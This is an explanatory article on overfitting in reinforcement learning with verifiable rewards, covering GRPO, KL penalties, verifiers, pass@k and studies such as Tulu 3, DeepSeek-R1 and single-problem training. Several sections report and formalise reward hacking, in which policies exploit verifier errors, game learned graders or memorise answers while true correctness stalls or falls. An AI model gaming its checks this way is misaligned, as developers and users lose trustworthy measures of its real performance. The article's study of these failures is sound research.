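# Overfitting in reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards: what it means and how to detect it

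## How does reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards work?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program accepts or rejects the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make accepted attempts more likely. Developers apply RLVR after pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), mostly to mathematics, programming and other tasks with clear right answers. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models trained with a checking function in place of the learned reward model used in earlier methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, after RLVR training that rewarded only correct answers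 and correct formatting.

Overfitting, in this setting, means that the measured reward goes up while the model gets no better at what people will use it for. The gains may be limited to the training problems, the answers may lose variety, the model may exploit errors in the checking program, or its reasoning on other kinds of task may get worse. All of these result from the same training step, which is described in detail below.

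### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base model is that model before reinforcement learning. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, usually a long stretch of reasoning that ends in a final answer. The verifier is whatever accepts a rollout (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0).

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The prompt asks for the surface area of a 3×3×3 wooden cube with three centred 1×1 tunnels drilled through it, one between each pair of opposite faces. The right answer is 72. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produced eight rollouts, of which two ended in 72 and six in 84. Counting the walls of every tunnel in full, without accounting for the tunnels meeting in the middle, gives 84. A verifier that compares the final number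 with 72 returns 1 for the two correct rollouts and 0 for the other six.

The next job is to turn those rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is positive if it did better than some baseline and negative if it did worse. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, in which the baseline is simply the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt together with the rollout's own. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$,

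$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the cube, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing it gives +1.62 and −0.54. DeepSeekMath used rewards from a learned model, and DeepSeek-R1 later combined GRPO with rule-based checks. Most modern RLVR systems use GRPO or one of its variants, according to *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026).

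The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollouts with positive advantage and lowers it in the others. In the original form of GRPO, token $t$ of rollout $i$ gets the score

$$L_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The trainer averages these scores over the tokens of each rollout and then over the $G$ rollouts, and it maximises the result minus a penalty that the next part explains. In the formula, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives to token $t$, divided by the probability at the moment of sampling. The clip removes the incentive to push a token any further once its probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the intended direction. This only matters when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. DeepSeekMath made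 one update per batch, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 successive updates.

$A_i$ has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout contains a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with the rest. A rollout that reaches 72 through two mistakes that happen to cancel out gets the same advantage as one with sound geometry.

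The advantages also depend heavily on how many of the eight rollouts succeed:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

If all eight rollouts end in 72 later in training, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight fail. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, which is why implementations add a small constant to the denominator. Zhu and colleagues calculate how often a group of eight contains both successes and failures: 99% of the time if the policy's chance of success is one half, 90% if it is a quarter, and 66% if it is an eighth. Their method discards groups with identical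 rewards. It also skips the division by the standard deviation and compares each rollout with the average of the other seven, so in the cube example correct rollouts would get +0.86 and incorrect ones −0.29. Such variations are common, and "GRPO" in a paper's methods section can mean any of several formulas.

### The objective and the KL penalty

Without the machinery of groups and clipping, the quantity that RLVR maximises is short. *Tulu 3* and most later work write it more or less like this:

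$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\Big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average verifier reward over prompts $x$ from the training set $D$ and rollouts $y$ from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from the start of the reinforcement learning. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that were improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

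The weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty varies a lot between papers. DeepSeekMath used $\beta$ = 0.04 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001. The R1-Zero run also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the policy drifted but not how far it could end up from the base model. Zhu and colleagues use no penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also omits it, on the grounds that the penalty's effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or even harmful.

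*Tulu 3* reports contrary results. At lower values of $\beta$, the policy moved further from its starting point and the average score across all evaluations usually fell, though one set of runs was an exception. These findings may not conflict. The *Tulu 3* average included general knowledge, chat and safety, while papers that drop the penalty tend to use reasoning scores, and a policy could easily drift in ways that hurt only the abilities those papers don't measure.

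### Verifiers

In mathematics, the usual verifier is an answer matcher, which extracts the final answer from the rollout and compares it with a stored one. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the text. DeepSeek-R1 requires the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. The extraction method can change scores even when the model stays the same. In *Tulu 3*, looking for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

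For code, the verifier runs the program against a set of tests. HumanEval, an early benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems, has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A program that passes all the tests for its problem counts as correct, even if it fails on other inputs. Simple scripts can also check explicit constraints, such as whether a response has exactly three bullet points.

Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle give the strongest guarantee because they test every step of a proof against the rules of a formal logic. The formal statement has to match what the problem's author meant, and the proof has to be written in the checker's own language, so these tools can't check a proof in ordinary prose. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes data as unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can confirm the answer, with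 long written proofs as the main example.

When no mechanical check works, developers use grading models, which are other language models that read the rollout and judge it. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compares a single yes-or-no judgment with a checklist. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3 with the checklist instead of 0. Partial credit gives the model more feedback to learn from, but it also rewards incomplete answers. The DeepSeek-R1 team did not use learned graders for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to game them in large-scale training. All verifiers make some errors, so their verdicts can differ from true correctness, meaning whether the answer does what the task intended.

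### Pass@1, pass@k and entropy

A training run continuously reports the training reward, which is the average verifier score of rollouts on the training prompts. For evaluation, papers mostly report pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. An estimate from one answer per problem is noisy, because one lucky answer on a 30-problem test raises the score by 3.3 points. Researchers usually reduce this noise by sampling several answers to each problem and averaging the scores. Zhu and colleagues average over eight runs at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in training).

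Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw $n\geq k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible $k$-sized draws that contain no correct answer. For the cube problem, with 2 correct out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. The simpler formula $1-(1-0.25)^4$ gives only 0.68. It is biased downwards, and the bias is large when $n$ is small.

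Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. Suppose one model has a 25% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and another always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%, but the first has a pass@10 of about 94% and the second still has 25%. Real models fall in between. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Pass@k at large $k$ therefore depends on the variety of a model's answers as well as their quality. In the same experiments, the best sampling temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's distribution) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

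Entropy measures that spread more directly. When the policy is about to write token $t$ of an answer to prompt $x$, its entropy is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), a 99-to-1 choice 0.06, and a certain choice 0. Trainers log the average over all positions. In a run that *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes, the average for a search agent slid from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. That is roughly the difference between a typical two-way choice at 95 to 5 and one at 99 to 1. Variety does tend to fall during this kind of training.

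### Overfitting in supervised learning, and what is different here

The word "overfitting" comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known outputs. Early in training, error falls on both the training examples and held-out examples. After enough passes through the data, the model starts to fit quirks of the training examples, such as noise and mislabelled cases, and held-out error rises while training error keeps falling. The standard way to detect overfitting is to measure the gap between the two errors, and the standard remedy is to stop training near the point where held-out error is lowest.

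RLVR differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. First, the model writes new answers at every step. In supervised fine-tuning, every pass through the data presents the same target text, which a large enough model can memorize. RLVR has no target text, so when the cube problem comes up a second time, the policy produces eight new rollouts and the update uses those.

Second, a binary reward conveys little information. A supervised example gives feedback on every token, while a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still earn a single 0 or 1. That reward carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome was predictable. Zhu and colleagues calculate 0.81 bits per rollout for a group with 2 successes out of 8, and 0.54 bits for a group with 1. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the company Thinking Machines estimated that one of its experiments, with 10,000 mathematics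 problems and 32 rollouts each, could deliver at most 320,000 bits, and that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training, with 5.3 million rollouts, could deliver at most 5.3 million. Consistent with this, the company found that training a small add-on to the network could match training the whole network. In one case, the add-on had about 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion.

Overfitting is still possible despite both differences, because the prompts and their stored answers stay fixed and developers go through them repeatedly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes over its questions. The *Tulu 3* developers made about 13 passes over 7,473 prompts in their test runs, and for the final models they picked the checkpoint that did best on a development set instead of the last one. The rewards can also supply enough information to specify an answer. Every AIME answer is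 a whole number below 1,000, which takes about 10 bits to specify, and 32 rollouts on one problem can supply up to 32 bits.

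## What counts as overfitting when a model writes its own training answers?

In RLVR, the policy generates new answers at every step, and the training reward is computed on them. Sampling more answers to the training prompts would therefore only reproduce that reward. To find overfitting, a researcher has to change the prompts or how the answers are judged.

### Three gaps

Take one checkpoint and average over single sampled answers. $R_{\text{train}}$ is the verifier score on the training prompts, i.e. the training reward. $R_{\text{test}}$ is the same verifier's score on unseen prompts of the same kind. $C_{\text{test}}$ is true correctness on those unseen prompts, and $C_{\text{use}}$ is true correctness on the prompts people send once the model is in use. Then

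$$R_{\text{train}}-C_{\text{use}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{test}})}_{\text{train-test gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{test}}-C_{\text{test}})}_{\text{verifier gap}}+\underbrace{(C_{\text{test}}-C_{\text{use}})}_{\text{deployment gap}}$$

In the sum, $R_{\text{test}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the first and last terms remain. This is true of any four numbers, regardless of how training works.

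Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model before and after RLVR:

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Verifier score on unseen prompts | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| True correctness on unseen prompts | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| True correctness in use | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Train-test gap | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Verifier gap | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Deployment gap | 0.06 | 0.11 |

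After training, the gaps add up to 0.32 (0.92 − 0.60). But 0.10 of that was there before training began, so RLVR didn't cause it, and the growth in the gaps is a better measure of overfitting. Training reward rose by 0.42, but correctness in use rose by 0.20, a bit less than half as much. The gaps grew by the remaining 0.22.

A change in the train-test gap is better evidence of overfitting than the gap's size at any one point. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the MATH training problems. After pass 5, its success rate on those problems climbed from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its score on 500 held-out problems stayed at around 72%. The gap therefore went from roughly −3 points to +5, and that eight-point shift is the sign of overfitting. The negative gap at pass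 5 may only mean that the held-out problems were a little easier, or that the two measurements used different sampling settings.

Verifiers make errors in both directions, so the verifier gap equals the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are correct but rejected. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the gap equals the share of wrong answers accepted. In the invented example, that would be 9% of all answers, or 11% of the accepted ones. If the verifier also rejected correct answers amounting to 4% of the total, accepted wrong answers would have to make up 13% of the total to produce the same gap.

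Measuring this gap requires some source of truth besides the verifier. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trains models with deliberately faulty verifiers and tracks both the reward they give and true task performance. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter policy with a degraded verifier and uses an exact one to score every rollout that the degraded one rewards. Developers of ordinary systems have no exact verifier (they would train with it if they did), so they have to audit a sample of answers. Correctness in use is harder still to measure, since it takes both real prompts and a trustworthy judgment of each answer.

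The order of the steps also affects how the total is divided into gaps, but not the total itself. Suppose the training set wrongly stores 84 as the answer to the cube problem from the previous section, and the policy learns to output 84 for that prompt alone. Training reward goes up and nothing changes on unseen prompts, so this is part of the train-test gap in the formula. A researcher who first compared the verifier with the truth on the training prompts would count the same failure as part of the verifier gap.

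### A guarantee for the train-test gap

The train-test gap is the only one of the three with a standard theory behind it. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, split it into an error from having a limited set of prompts and an error from sampling a limited number of answers to each. With $m$ training prompts, $n$ answers per prompt, and a change to the weights that compresses to $B$ bits, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

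$$R_{\text{new}}\ \geq\ R_{\text{train}}-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+2\ln B+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for a reward between 0 and 1, where $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected reward on new prompts from the same source. More answers per prompt can shrink the factor in front from 2 to 1 and no further. After that, only more prompts or a simpler update will tighten the guarantee.

The margin depends heavily on the size of the update. With 7,500 prompts, many answers to each and 95% confidence, an update that compresses to 100 bits gives a margin of about 0.07. An add-on of 3 million parameters at 16 bits each gives a margin of about 47, which is too large to be useful for a score that can't exceed 1. The researchers therefore trained a large update first and distilled it into a tiny one, which kept 84–97% of the larger model's performance. The resulting guarantees came within 6–11%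 of the small models' measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries.

This is good evidence that RLVR can teach something that carries over to new prompts, at least when the update is very small. But the theorem uses the same reward function for old and new prompts, so a policy that fools the verifier equally often on both passes easily. For prompts from a different source, the researchers need a labelled sample from that source, which amounts to measuring the deployment gap directly.

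### Why lost variety escapes the sum

All four quantities in the formula are averages over single answers, like pass@1. Training could turn a model that solves each problem some of the time into one that always solves some problems and never solves the others, without changing the average or, therefore, the three gaps.

The run on MATH problems described above showed a milder effect. Between passes 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Detecting this requires comparing pass@k at several values of $k$ with the results of the base model or an earlier checkpoint on the same prompts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues define overtraining relative to a chosen reference metric, so an update can count as overtraining for pass@256 and still be useful for pass@1.

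### Training levels and test levels

Before language models, researchers studied overfitting in reinforcement learning mostly with games, and they commonly tested agents in the same environments used for training. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used separate sets of generated mazes for training and testing. On the simplest type of maze, agents trained on 10 mazes reached the maximum reward of 2.1 per maze in training but scored below zero on new mazes. The best agents trained on 10,000 mazes scored about 2 on new ones. A perfect training reward therefore didn't show how well an agent would do on new mazes.

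They also randomly assigned each object in the training mazes a positive or negative reward, which stayed fixed for that maze, so there was nothing general to learn. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still earned about 2.0 in training but slightly less than zero on the test set, so they must have memorized the mazes.

At the time, researchers often guarded against overfitting by adding randomness to the evaluation, such as making the agent repeat its previous move a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that overfitted agents still scored well on their training mazes despite this randomness, and they recommended separate test levels even for noisy games. The same reasoning applies to RLVR, where sampled answers vary slightly but the prompts stay the same.

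In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured overfitting as the gap between training and test performance. They used CoinRun, a platform game of theirs in which the agent has to reach a coin at the far end of a level. They found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and some even with 16,000. Standard remedies from supervised learning, including penalties on large weights and random alterations to the images, narrowed the gap. Adding randomness during training helped more.

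In both studies the reward was the designers' actual goal, and the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels. The verifier gap and the deployment gap were therefore zero by construction, and "overfitting" could only mean the train-test gap.

### Overoptimisation of a learned reward

A different line of work comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses and then train the policy to score well on that model. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a policy optimises such a proxy too hard. Asking people to judge every checkpoint would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement.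 They then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by the gold model.

As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The curve returns to zero, the score of the untrained policy, at $e\,d^*$. So if the fit holds that far out, a policy that travels about 2.7 times as far as the best checkpoint has lost everything it gained. (The formula probably fails very near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.)

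Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation by the gap between proxy and gold scores, which corresponds to the verifier gap in RLVR. This gap can grow while true performance is still improving. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the true score rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. The gap then keeps widening as the proxy score rises, but the true score never drops. In their experiments the gold scores did drop, so this kind of noise can't fully explain the results.

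Some definitions count only the stage at which true performance falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes overoptimisation as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. By that standard, a run that gains 42 points of reward and 20 points of correctness hasn't overoptimised, even though its reward curve greatly overstates the improvement in correctness.

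### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

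In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement by one standard and is a deterioration by the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the second. If the proxy instead rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner.

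Safe proxies like this are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all randomised policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant. For example, suppose an RLVR verifier accepts a wrong answer to a prompt. A policy that always gives that answer gets full reward but is never correct, while a policy that gives a right answer half the time and a rejected one otherwise gets less reward but is correct more often. So almost every imperfect verifier is hackable, including many that no training run will exploit.

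Developers need to know whether a particular run moves between such policies. Moya and colleagues apply the definition to RLVR by treating verifier reward as the proxy and correctness as the true return. If the verifier accepts a share $p$ of answers and a share $q$ of those are wrong, correctness is $p(1-q)$. Suppose $p$ rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while $q$ rises from 5% to 11%. Correctness still rises, from 0.665 to 0.712. If $q$ rises to 20% instead, correctness falls to 0.64 even though reward has risen, so the two checkpoints form the kind of pair Skalse and colleagues describe.

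Later papers define reward hacking differently. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), hacking occurs only if the optimised policy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy, so a run that peaks and then loses half its gains doesn't qualify. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses the term for optimising the verifier's acceptance criteria in place of the intended task, which doesn't require correctness to fall. In the invented example, if the verifier rejects no correct answers, the share of accepted answers that were wrong grew from 8% to 11% while correctness rose by 25 points. This is verifier exploitation, but whether it is also reward hacking depends on the definition.

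### Narrow and broad uses of the word

In its narrow use, "overfitting" refers only to the train-test gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term this way, distinguishing overfitting, in which training and test scores "measure the same task on different data splits", from overoptimisation, in which the model's improvement on the proxy is real but the proxy diverges from the goal. On this view, a growing verifier gap is reward hacking, and a growing deployment gap is distribution shift, or forgetting if the model has lost abilities it used to have.

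*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats the two problems separately. The project trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. Validation reward was lower than training reward on average, which the paper describes as consistent with overfitting. The paper also warns that programs earned partial credit if they compiled but failed verification, so rising reward didn't by itself show that the model had become better at writing programs that pass verification.

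In its broad use, "overfitting" covers every gain in reward that fails to carry over to what people want from the model. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* gave a reasonable argument for this use: a score on a finite sample is a proxy, so ordinary overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law (the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it). Learned rewards make the distinction even less clear, because a train-test gap in the reward model can cause a verifier gap in the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, notes that a reward model can overfit its training data and connects this to overoptimisation.

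The broad use of "overfitting" fits what users experience, since someone with a wrong answer doesn't care which gap it came from. It also stops a developer from declaring a model free of overfitting after checking only one of the three gaps. But it hides the cause. Suppose a run has a training reward of 0.92, a verifier score of 0.91 on unseen prompts, and true correctness of 0.50. The policy has learned a trick that also works on new prompts, so in the narrow sense it has hardly overfitted. Calling this "overfitting" may lead a developer to try early stopping, the standard remedy. But the held-out score contains the same verifier errors, so stopping when it peaks could select the checkpoint that exploits them most.

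More varied prompts are a sensible response to a train-test gap, but they do little for a verifier gap if the same faulty verifier scores the new answers. A verifier gap calls for better tests, a stricter answer matcher or audits of accepted answers. A learned verifier may also need more training data. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, while four times as many comparisons did substantially better. In their experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score available at a given distance from the starting policy. For a deployment gap, the training prompts need to be more like those in real use, or training has to preserve the abilities that real use requires.

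Narrowing the gap between training reward and test score can make a model worse at other tasks. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, paused training every ten steps and kept only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. Standard training reached a much higher training reward on an arithmetic puzzle but only a marginally different test score, and they called the excess reward "implicit reward overfitting". However, the models trained with their method did markedly worse on a safety benchmark. When the researchers instead took several finished RLVR models and reduced the changes to the strongest direction once, most also got worse at general knowledge and instruction-following. They concluded that their method reduced the apparent overfitting but was not a good way to train models.

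## When does rising training reward stop improving performance on new problems?

Early in training, reward and test performance usually rise together. The first updates tend to teach habits that help with almost any problem, such as putting the answer where the verifier looks for it, and every prompt in the batch pushes the weights in the same direction. If a change helps with only one prompt, training reinforces it only when that prompt comes up again, so a train-test gap depends on repeating prompts.

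During the first pass through the data, the policy answers each prompt before any update has used it, so the logged training reward is effectively a score on new problems. Unless the training set contains near-duplicates, a gap between training reward and performance on new problems can appear only from the second pass onwards.

### Fitting a prompt with fresh rollouts

Suppose training repeats the cube problem from the first section. The verifier checks only the last number, so any change to the weights that makes 72 more likely after this prompt will raise the reward. The policy could learn to account for the tunnels meeting in the middle, or it could learn to link the wording of the prompt to 72 and write some plausible geometry before it. In the second case, all eight rollouts would differ and earn a reward of 1, but the policy would be no better at the same problem with a 5×5×5 cube.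 Since every token in an accepted rollout gets the same advantage, the update would reinforce the irrelevant geometry too.

Short answers are easy to memorize because a few dozen rewards can be enough to specify one. Training on a small set of problems provides far more than that. With 8 problems, 64 prompts per batch and 8 rollouts per prompt, the policy gets 64 rewards for each problem at every step.

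### Training on 8 to 2,048 problems

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used those settings for their smallest runs in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science (physics, chemistry and biology) and two algorithmic puzzles, which they call "graph". For each model, they sampled 16 answers to every problem and kept the problems with 1 to 15 correct answers. From these they drew training sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems, balancing the difficulty levels as evenly as possible. (The largest graph sets had 882 problems for Qwen and 256 for Llama.) Every run lasted 496 updates, enough for 15.5 passes over 2,048 problems or 3,968 passes over 8.

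The saturation step is the first step at which training reward comes within 1% of its maximum:

$$t_{\text{sat}}=\min\{\,t\leq T-50:\ \bar r_t\geq 0.99\,\bar r_{\max}\}$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average training reward at step $t$, $\bar r_{\max}$ is the highest value in the whole run, and $T$ is the number of steps. Because the formula uses the run's maximum, nobody can compute the saturation step until the run is over. If $M(t)$ is a test score at step $t$, the gain before saturation and the largest further gain after it are

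$$\Delta_{\text{sat}}=M(t_{\text{sat}})-M(0),\qquad \Delta_{\text{post}}=\max_{t\geq t_{\text{sat}}}M(t)-M(t_{\text{sat}})$$

The results below are from training on 8 problems. MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 competition problems, SCP-Hard is a set of 50 science questions that the untrained models rarely got right, and Quantum Lock is one of the puzzles.

| Training domain (test) | Model | Saturation step | Gain before, points | Largest gain after, points |
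|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science (SCP-Hard) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Graph (Quantum Lock) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

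The −1.9 gain after saturation conflicts with the formula, which can't give a negative value because its range includes the saturation step itself. The figure presumably comes from later checkpoints only. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, the paper's main table gives 32.1 points, but its appendix gives 42.6.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that how long training reward rises before it saturates mainly determines whether a model generalizes. On their account, Llama reaches the maximum quickly by memorizing the training problems, while Qwen takes longer because it is learning something it can apply to other problems. They attribute the difference to pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math was trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, and even Qwen saturated faster on the puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

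In mathematics and science, the step at which training reward saturates separates the two model families, but it is less reliable for ranking models by how much they gain. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much earlier than the math version of the model but gained more on MATH-500. On Quantum Lock, the Llama model saturated at step 29 and gained more than Qwen. The Llama models had also been instruction-tuned before this training, while the Qwen models had not.

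The researchers also compared runs with training sets of different sizes at the step where the 8-problem run saturated. At step 302, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on 2,048 mathematics problems scored 1.1 points lower on average than the same model trained on 8. For Llama in science, the model trained on the larger set scored 5.1 points higher at step 61. Over whole runs, Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalize meaningfully, while Qwen's scores in mathematics and science hardly depended on the number of problems.

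### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single well-chosen problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on a set of 1,209 problems.

One training problem gives the pressure of the wind on a sail and asks for the wind's speed. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7, although the dataset lists it as 12.8. Before training, the model could usually do every step except calculating the cube root, and 57.8% of its answers were already 12.7 or 12.70. Each training batch contained 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts sampled for each copy.

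When a model was trained on a single problem about a sail, its training accuracy came close to 100% before step 100. Its average score on six mathematics tests then rose by another 3.4 points up to step 1,540. By step 1,860, after more than a million rollouts, it was answering the sail problem with long multilingual gibberish, with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500, so overfitting badly to the training problem had not visibly harmed its performance on others. In a run that used a geometry problem instead, the average test score rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

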